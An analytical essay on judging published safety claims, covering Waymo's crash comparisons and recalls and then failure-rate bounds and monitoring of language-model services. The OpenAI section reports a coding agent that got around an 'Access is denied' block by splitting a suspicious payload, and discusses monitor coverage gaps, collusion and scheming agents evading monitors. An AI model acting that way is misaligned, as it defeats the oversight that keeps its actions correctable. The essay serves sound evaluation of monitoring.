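Waymo's comparison combines data from all of its software versions. The company says that splitting the record would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles make up most of it. About 37% of the 271.3 million miles date from the first half of 2026. The combined record is a reasonable way to measure how many crashes the service has avoided so far, but it doesn't establish how safe the current release is.

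Waymo could now measure the safety of each software release separately, at least for common outcomes. At its recent pace, a release in use for a month would cover about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have about 63 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo would have about 11 at its usual rate, so a serious decline in safety would be visible. But human drivers would have only three or four crashes with serious injuries, which is too few to detect anything but a very large change.

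Zhao and colleagues suggest that the overall rate might stay constant while the driving software changes if a simple, separate safety system prevents most accidents. The rate would then depend largely on that system's reliability. They offer this only as a first approximation, and a major update or a new environment could change the rate.

Waymo is preparing for more than 20 additional cities, including Tokyo and London, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. None of the cities in the current comparison gets much snow, so the record provides almost no evidence about driving in snow.

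### The stopped school buses

In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses. The company explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A car would stop for a bus with flashing lights, then drive on because its software classified it as being in the bus's way. The feature for keeping out of the way of buses was older, but the fault appeared only with a release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour.

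Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Those miles could not have revealed a fault that did not yet exist. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations issued between late September and mid-November. The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, so it received roughly one of these citations per 1.5 million miles. Over the whole record to June 2026, the same 12 citations average one per 23 million miles.

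The fault does not affect the crash comparison, because Waymo reported no collisions from it. Even if it had caused ten injury crashes, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. Waymo also told the regulator that the cars' systems for detecting people and avoiding collisions still worked. That may well be true, but 12 passes without a collision could not rule out a collision rate as high as 22% per pass.

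Citations also undercount violations, because somebody has to see the car and issue one. Before the recall, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about 19 documented incidents in Austin alone, though they may not all have had the same cause.

Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November, but the violations continued. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, describes one from 12 January. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The update could not have prevented the worker's mistake, so an assessor has to treat the remote staff as part of the system. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which suggests that human drivers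 often break this rule too.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a review of Waymo's software fix for school bus violations in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the regulator is keeping the number of incidents confidential, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time. Outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate before or after the fix without knowing how many school buses the cars met.

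### Floods, barriers and closed lanes

Other recalls have concerned particular situations. One in May 2025, recorded in NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025), covered software that could steer a car into a barrier. Another followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty car detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers software dating back to March 2022. By the time of the recall, Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles, but presumably very few through deep water on fast roads. As an interim measure, the company restricted driving where such floods were likely.

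Waymo first opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following spring, its cars repeatedly entered construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one case on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, then seven on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The cases came together partly because the cars ran the same software in the same conditions. When one car misreads a closed lane, others that reach the same spot are likely to do the same. Human drivers also make mistakes at confusing roadworks, but they do not all run the same program. The average case in this list belongs to a group of about six, so for estimating a rate, the 13 cases provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

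Waymo updated its software in June and resumed freeway driving. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles.

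Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury. A separate recall followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer.

The incidents that followed the June update support Littlewood's cautious advice to treat repaired software as new. Waymo's published comparison also doesn't cover the driving involved in either freeway recall. It includes only surface streets, so the 82% reduction may not hold on freeways.

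### How strong the case for a safety benefit is

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers. The difference is large enough that neither substantial errors in the benchmark nor dependence between crashes would eliminate it. If clustering made the variance nine times as large as it would be with independent crashes, the interval for the reduction in injury crashes would widen only to 74 to 90%. Even if all three serious crashes had come from a single fault, the upper end of a 95% interval would be about 17 serious crashes, well below the 58 expected with human drivers.

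It is reasonable to be concerned about the source of the evidence, because Waymo produced or took part in most of the comparisons and writes the crash reports they depend on. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. But the law requires Waymo to report crashes, the regulator can investigate omissions, and Waymo publishes the mileage and crash identifiers that outsiders need to repeat the calculation. For omissions to explain the gap, Waymo would have to have left out more than 800 injury crashes.

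A more difficult objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and tired drivers. This benchmark is right for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace average driving, but a passenger may want to know whether a Waymo is safer than a sober taxi driver. Waymo says no public data provide the crash counts and mileage needed for that comparison.

Crash rates also leave out violations that happened to cause no crash. A city can therefore reasonably accept that robotaxis reduce injuries overall and still keep them away from school buses or roadworks until the company shows it has fixed a particular fault.

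### What differs for language models

Assessing a language-model service is harder than assessing a driverless car. A deployed airbag is easy to recognise, but a wrong answer about a medicine may look exactly like a right one, and the user may never discover the mistake. The harm can also happen later and elsewhere, when nobody connects it with the conversation.

Car companies in the US must report even minor crashes under one set of definitions, whereas Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires record-keeping but not the publication of comparable failure counts. Mileage is also published for cars, but outsiders can learn how many sessions a chatbot handled, and what they were about, only if its operator discloses this.

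A human benchmark is often missing as well. The sample log has one moderate failure per 20,000 sessions, but that could be better or worse than the rate for the staff who did the work before. To find out, the operator would need people to handle comparable requests and reviewers to apply the same definition of failure to their work. Reviewers would also have to check both sets equally carefully, or the one they checked less carefully would seem more reliable.

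## Writing the claim and checking a published one

If an operator announces only that its critical-failure rate is "below 3 in 10 million", a buyer lacks most of the information needed to check it. To make the claim defensible, the operator also needs to state the kind of failure, the system and period the record covers, and the assumptions used to calculate the number.

### The parts of a claim

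Ten entries are enough for most logs. The table shows them for the sample log's critical failures, using the 60% sensitivity and bursts of 20 from earlier examples.

| Part of the claim | Entry for the sample log |
|---|---|
| Failure | A session that causes serious and lasting harm, under a rule written before the review |
| Unit | One session |
| Release | The fifth, with the same model, instructions, tools and safeguards throughout |
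| Period | Days 121 to 150 |
| Exposure | 2 million sessions, with no confirmed critical failure |
| Coverage | The monitor processed every session |
| Sensitivity | 60%, measured on moderate failures and assumed for critical ones |
| Dependence | Failures come in bursts averaging 20, and the monitor catches all of a burst or none of it |
| Bound | 5 in 100,000 sessions, at 95% confidence if the two entries above are right |
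| Future use | The next 2 million sessions on the same release, with similar users and tasks |

The operator could state the claim in one sentence: "On release five, fewer than 5 sessions in 100,000 cause serious and lasting harm, with 95% confidence, provided our monitor catches at least 60% of bursts and bursts average no more than 20 failures." The conditions are the part a press release is most likely to omit, and the number means little without them.

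The coverage entry also matters because even a small gap can greatly raise the worst-case rate. If the monitor had skipped 1,000 of the 2 million sessions and nobody knew why, the worst-case rate would be 1 in 2,000, ten times the bound in the table.

### Combining the corrections

The bound starts from the rule of three, and each correction multiplies it.

| Step | Multiply by | Bound, per 10 million sessions |
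|---|---:|---:|
| All 10 million sessions, ideal conditions | | 3 |
| The monitor misses 40% of bursts | 1.67 | 5 |
| Bursts average 20 failures | 20 | 100 |
| Only the fifth release counts | 5 | 500 |

The result is 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000, which happens to equal the raw rate of confirmed moderate failures. Under these assumptions, the operator cannot use the log to show that critical failures are rarer than confirmed moderate ones.

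The factor of 1.67 applies only if the monitor misses whole bursts. If it caught each failure separately with 60% probability, the final bound would be 3.1 in 100,000.

An assessor can multiply the three factors because one corrects how many bursts the monitor sees, another how many failures each burst contains, and the third how many sessions count as evidence. But an assessor who has already reduced the number of sessions to an effective sample size cannot also multiply by burst length, since that would correct for the same clustering twice.

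None of the three factors is known exactly. If the 60% catch rate came from a trial in which the monitor caught 60 of 100 known failures, allowing for chance in that trial raises the bound to 7.4 in 100,000. If the monitor catches only 10% of critical failures, the bound is 30 in 100,000. If bursts average 100 failures instead of 20, the bound is 25 in 100,000.

If the assessor calculates separate 95% limits for the rate of detected bursts, the sensitivity and the burst length, the chance that all three are right could be as low as 85%. Each limit would need about 98.3% confidence to keep the total at 95%. The sample log contains no critical failures, so it can't be used to calculate a limit for burst length. The 95% in the operator's sentence therefore covers only the chance that the record was clean by luck, and the burst length remains a judgement that the operator has to defend.

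### What the bound means for the next month

At the current level of use, the next 2 million sessions will take 30 days. The log does not rule out a failure rate of 5 in 100,000, which would produce about 100 failed sessions in that time, in about five bursts. The monitor would catch three of the five bursts on average, so staff would probably learn of the problem, but only after people had suffered serious harm.

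A forecast is different from the bound. With the flat prior used earlier, the assessor would expect about 1.7 bursts over the next 30 days and would put the chance of at least one at 62.5%, or at 50% if the monitor caught everything. An assessor with good evidence from design reviews and tests could justify a much lower figure, but most of the support for it would come from outside the log.

The corrections also raise the limit for small buyers. A hospital planning 10,000 sessions could expect at most 0.003 critical failures under ideal conditions, but up to 0.5 with all three corrections.

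To support a claim of 1 in a million, the operator would now need 100 million clean sessions on a single release. Collecting them would take about four years at current traffic. In the ideal case, the log was easily enough to support the same claim.

### Which extra data would lower the bound most

| New evidence | Bound, per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---:|
| None | 5 |
| The monitor catches every burst | 3 |
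| Another 30 clean days on the fifth release | 2.5 |
| Bursts average six failures | 1.5 |
| The fifth release is no worse than the first four | 1 |
| Critical failures occur singly | 0.25 |

In principle, evidence about burst length could lower the bound the most, and the operator can collect it before any critical failure occurs. Engineers can trace each moderate failure to its cause and count how many sessions that cause affected. They can also rehearse a shutdown to see how many sessions would run before somebody stopped the service. The operator probably can't show that critical failures always occur singly, but might be able to show that bursts average six failures.

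Evidence that the fifth release is no worse than its predecessors would lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, further than an average burst of six would. But this evidence is harder to get, because similar numbers of moderate failures would be only weak support.

A perfect monitor would lower the bound only to 3 in 100,000. Even so, an operator should probably measure sensitivity to critical failures first, because the 60% figure comes from failures of a different kind. If the monitor flagged all of 100 realistic planted failures, each with a different cause, the assessor could say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 97% of such failures. If it flagged only ten of them, the test would have kept the operator from publishing a bound several times too low.

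### What a log supports best

The same log can support some claims well and others hardly at all. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. **What reviewers detected.** The sample log shows 500 confirmed moderate failures and no confirmed critical ones. A single confirmed case is also enough to show that a failure can happen.
2. **Rates of common failures.** At 60% sensitivity, the log implies about 833 moderate failures. Allowing for clustering both in time and within accounts gives a rate between about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 9,000 sessions, which is precise enough for planning staff time or refunds.
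3. **Comparisons of releases run side by side.** If the operator assigns sessions at random to two releases during the same weeks, both meet the same kinds of user and the same outages.
4. **The near-term rate of an unchanged release.** This requires next month's users and tasks to resemble last month's.
5. **Very low rates of severe failures.** These depend on every entry in the claim, including the ones that the operator knows least about.

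Comparisons rank below single rates because the difference between two counts is less certain than either count. Suppose two releases each handle a million sessions, with 50 moderate failures in one and 75 in the other. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors if failures are independent, so a 50% increase is only just detectable. The monitor may also make different errors on the two releases. The five releases in the sample log ran one after another, so they can't be compared side by side.

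Developers can also compare models in controlled tests. In separate evaluations of coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the absolute rates were low. An operator can use a result like this to decide which release needs closer monitoring, even if neither rate would be the same in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's March 2026 report

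OpenAI's clean record for its coding agents comes from a monitoring system that used the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review each session after it ended. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor read the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, assigned a category and a severity level, and sent suspicious cases to people.

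Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and no real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of traffic.

If "tens of millions" means 20 million trajectories, the rule of three gives a bound of 1.5 in 10 million. If it means 50 million, the bound is 0.6 in 10 million. Checking these bounds against the claim form shows how much they leave unspecified, though a reader might be tempted to take them from the report.

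| Part of the claim | What OpenAI reported | What a reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | No alert at the highest severity | The written rule for that level |
| Unit | Trajectories for exposure, conversations for alerts | The number of trajectories in a conversation |
| Release | Standard internal coding deployments | Separate counts for each model and set of instructions |
| Period | Five months | The dates of any changes to the agents or the monitor |
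| Exposure | Tens of millions | The exact number |
| Coverage | More than 99.9% of traffic | How the remaining traffic differs |
| Sensitivity | All cases that staff reported, and a perfect score on one test | The share of real serious failures that the monitor catches |
| Dependence | No figure | The number of users, repeated tasks and failures per cause |
| Bound | No figure | A bound that allows for the entries above |
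| Future use | No figure | The models and amount of work the record is meant to cover |

#### Exposure and coverage

The system changed during the five months. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting up a suspicious payload so that no single step looked wrong. OpenAI concluded that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, after which similar incidents became rarer but did not stop. The fix was sensible, but it started a new release partway through the record.

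The 0.1% gap could contain up to 20,000 of 20 million trajectories. If all of them had failed, the rate would be 1 in 1,000. More plausibly, they fail up to 100 times as often as the rest, since most came from bespoke or local setups, and that raises the bound by only about 10%. For the March record, the gap in coverage is therefore a smaller problem than the unknown sensitivity.

Coverage may not stay that high. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports estimates for a later period, which the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research published in October 2026. They found that 99.2% of the traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. But about 10% of that eligible traffic probably went unmonitored between May and July, because the monitor did not check compaction events, in which an agent condenses a long history. In total,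 about 11% of Codex traffic was therefore probably unmonitored, at least 100 times the share OpenAI had reported in March.

The later figure covers different months, so it does not show that the March figure was wrong. OpenAI's staff had already identified the compaction gap, and they fixed it during the exercise. But the missing traffic was not a random sample, because agents condense their history in long sessions, which also give them more chances to misbehave.

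The choice of denominator also matters here. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from the stronger models was eligible for monitoring. Cross specifies that this range is for traffic through the Responses API, a programming interface, and gives a separate, higher figure for Codex. A reader who saw only the lower range could easily misapply it to the coding agents.

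#### Sensitivity

OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure with confidence how many failures the monitor missed in open-ended real use. The first of its two pieces of indirect evidence was that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* objects that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. For the same reason, two detectors look better than they are when both miss the subtle cases.

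The number of employee reports matters too. If employees reported ten cases and the monitor caught them all, its sensitivity to such cases could still be as low as 74%. If it caught all of 50, the lower limit would be 94%.

The second piece of evidence was the monitor's perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes. OpenAI cautioned that the test was in several respects easier for the monitor than real use. Many of the 1,000 moderate alerts came from staff who were deliberately provoking the agents. Knowing how many of these provocations should have triggered the highest-level alert, and how many did, would show whether that alert works.

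The moderate count does not give a failure rate either. Dividing 1,000 by 20 million gives 1 in 20,000, but the staged attacks and any false alerts inflate that figure, and missed failures reduce it.

IT Brief UK infers from the counts that the biggest practical problem is agents trying too hard to finish a task, and that deliberate scheming is a lesser one. That may be right, but the inference assumes that the monitor catches both about equally well. Unlike an overeager agent, a scheming one would have a reason to hide what it was doing.

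#### What the record justifies

OpenAI can justifiably say that its monitor raised no highest-level alerts on real conversations over five months and tens of millions of trajectories. It can also say that its agents sometimes tried to get around restrictions, since one confirmed case is enough to support that claim. The record does not justify a numerical limit on how often serious misconduct occurs.

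If we borrow the sample log's assumptions, 20 million trajectories with 60% sensitivity, bursts of 20 and only a fifth of the record from the current release would give a bound of 1 in 40,000, about 170 times the simple bound. OpenAI's true figures could be better or worse.

### Monitoring to find and fix problems

In fairness, OpenAI built the system to catch misbehaviour and never claimed that it measured a failure rate. The company called it "practically useful" within its limits because it had found cases that staff would probably have missed and had led to better safeguards. By that standard, even a monitor that catches 10% of failures can be worth running, since fixing the cause of one failure may prevent many more.

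Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues more broadly that some failures appear only across the full range of real use, and describes using a reasoning model to detect and diagnose them from users' responses. OpenAI's experience later that year supports this argument. When the company gave staff limited access to its long-running model, new kinds of failure appeared that its pre-deployment tests had not caught.

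The reply is a persuasive defence of monitoring, but it doesn't justify citing the clean record as evidence of safety. A company can use its log to find faults even if the log's sensitivity is unknown and its sample is biased, but those problems make the log unsuitable for reassuring customers or regulators.

Critics also questioned whether a model would report misconduct by another copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher agreed that the company had to watch for collusion, but argued that the most capable models were currently the best monitors. He added that several monitors, including older models, reviewed each trajectory. Extra monitors help less when they miss the same failures. Two monitors that each catch 60% of failures will together catch 84% if the second catches 60% of what the first misses, but only 60% if both miss the same ones.

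Another critic asked how the monitor would handle attacks designed to evade it. The researcher replied that the model would first have to plan such an attack, and that the monitor should detect the plan because current models seemed unable to control what appears in their written reasoning. This argument is reasonable for the models of March 2026, but it rests on an assumption about the monitor's sensitivity that needs to be retested with every new model. The researcher said that training models to disguise their reasoning, in order to test the monitor, was a high priority.

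OpenAI has since expanded its methods. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes several layers, from probes that read a model's internal activity to a human response. It also covers tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic, the kinds of evidence an assessor would need to estimate sensitivity. *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, presents monitoring as one of three approaches, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, each with limits.

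Measuring the whole process becomes more important as layers are added. If four successive layers each passed on 90% of the real cases they received, only 66% would reach a person. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag simulated attacks but not how many of those attacks pass the later filters and reach human reviewers.

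The paper recommends that companies publish the share of model output they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of simulated attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. It also recommends that the simulated attacks resemble real ones. The sensitivity for the claim form is the share of attacks that reach review multiplied by the share of those that reviewers escalate. If 80% of attacks reached review and reviewers escalated 90% of those, the sensitivity would be 72%.

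Knowing the review delay helps an outsider estimate how large a burst of failures could get before the first alert. OpenAI's monitor reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their end. At 20 million trajectories in five months, about 2,800 would run in half an hour, so a fault that affected all of them could cause thousands of failures before an alert. To calculate a failure rate, an outsider would still need the exposure for each release and evidence of how failures cluster, which the paper's list does not include.

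OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Engineers elsewhere can use such case reports to look for the same faults in their own systems, but they cannot estimate from six selected cases how often the behaviour occurs.

### Questions to ask about a published claim

- What rule defines a failure, and did the operator write it before looking at the data?
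- How many sessions does the record cover, and do the failure counts use the same unit?
- Which release produced the record, and is it the one now in use?
- What share of sessions went unmonitored, and why?
- How did the operator measure the share of serious failures that the whole review process catches?
- How many sessions could one fault affect before somebody stopped it?
- How far does the bound move if the sensitivity or burst length is worse than the operator assumed?
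- How much future use does the claim cover, and will the users and tasks be similar?
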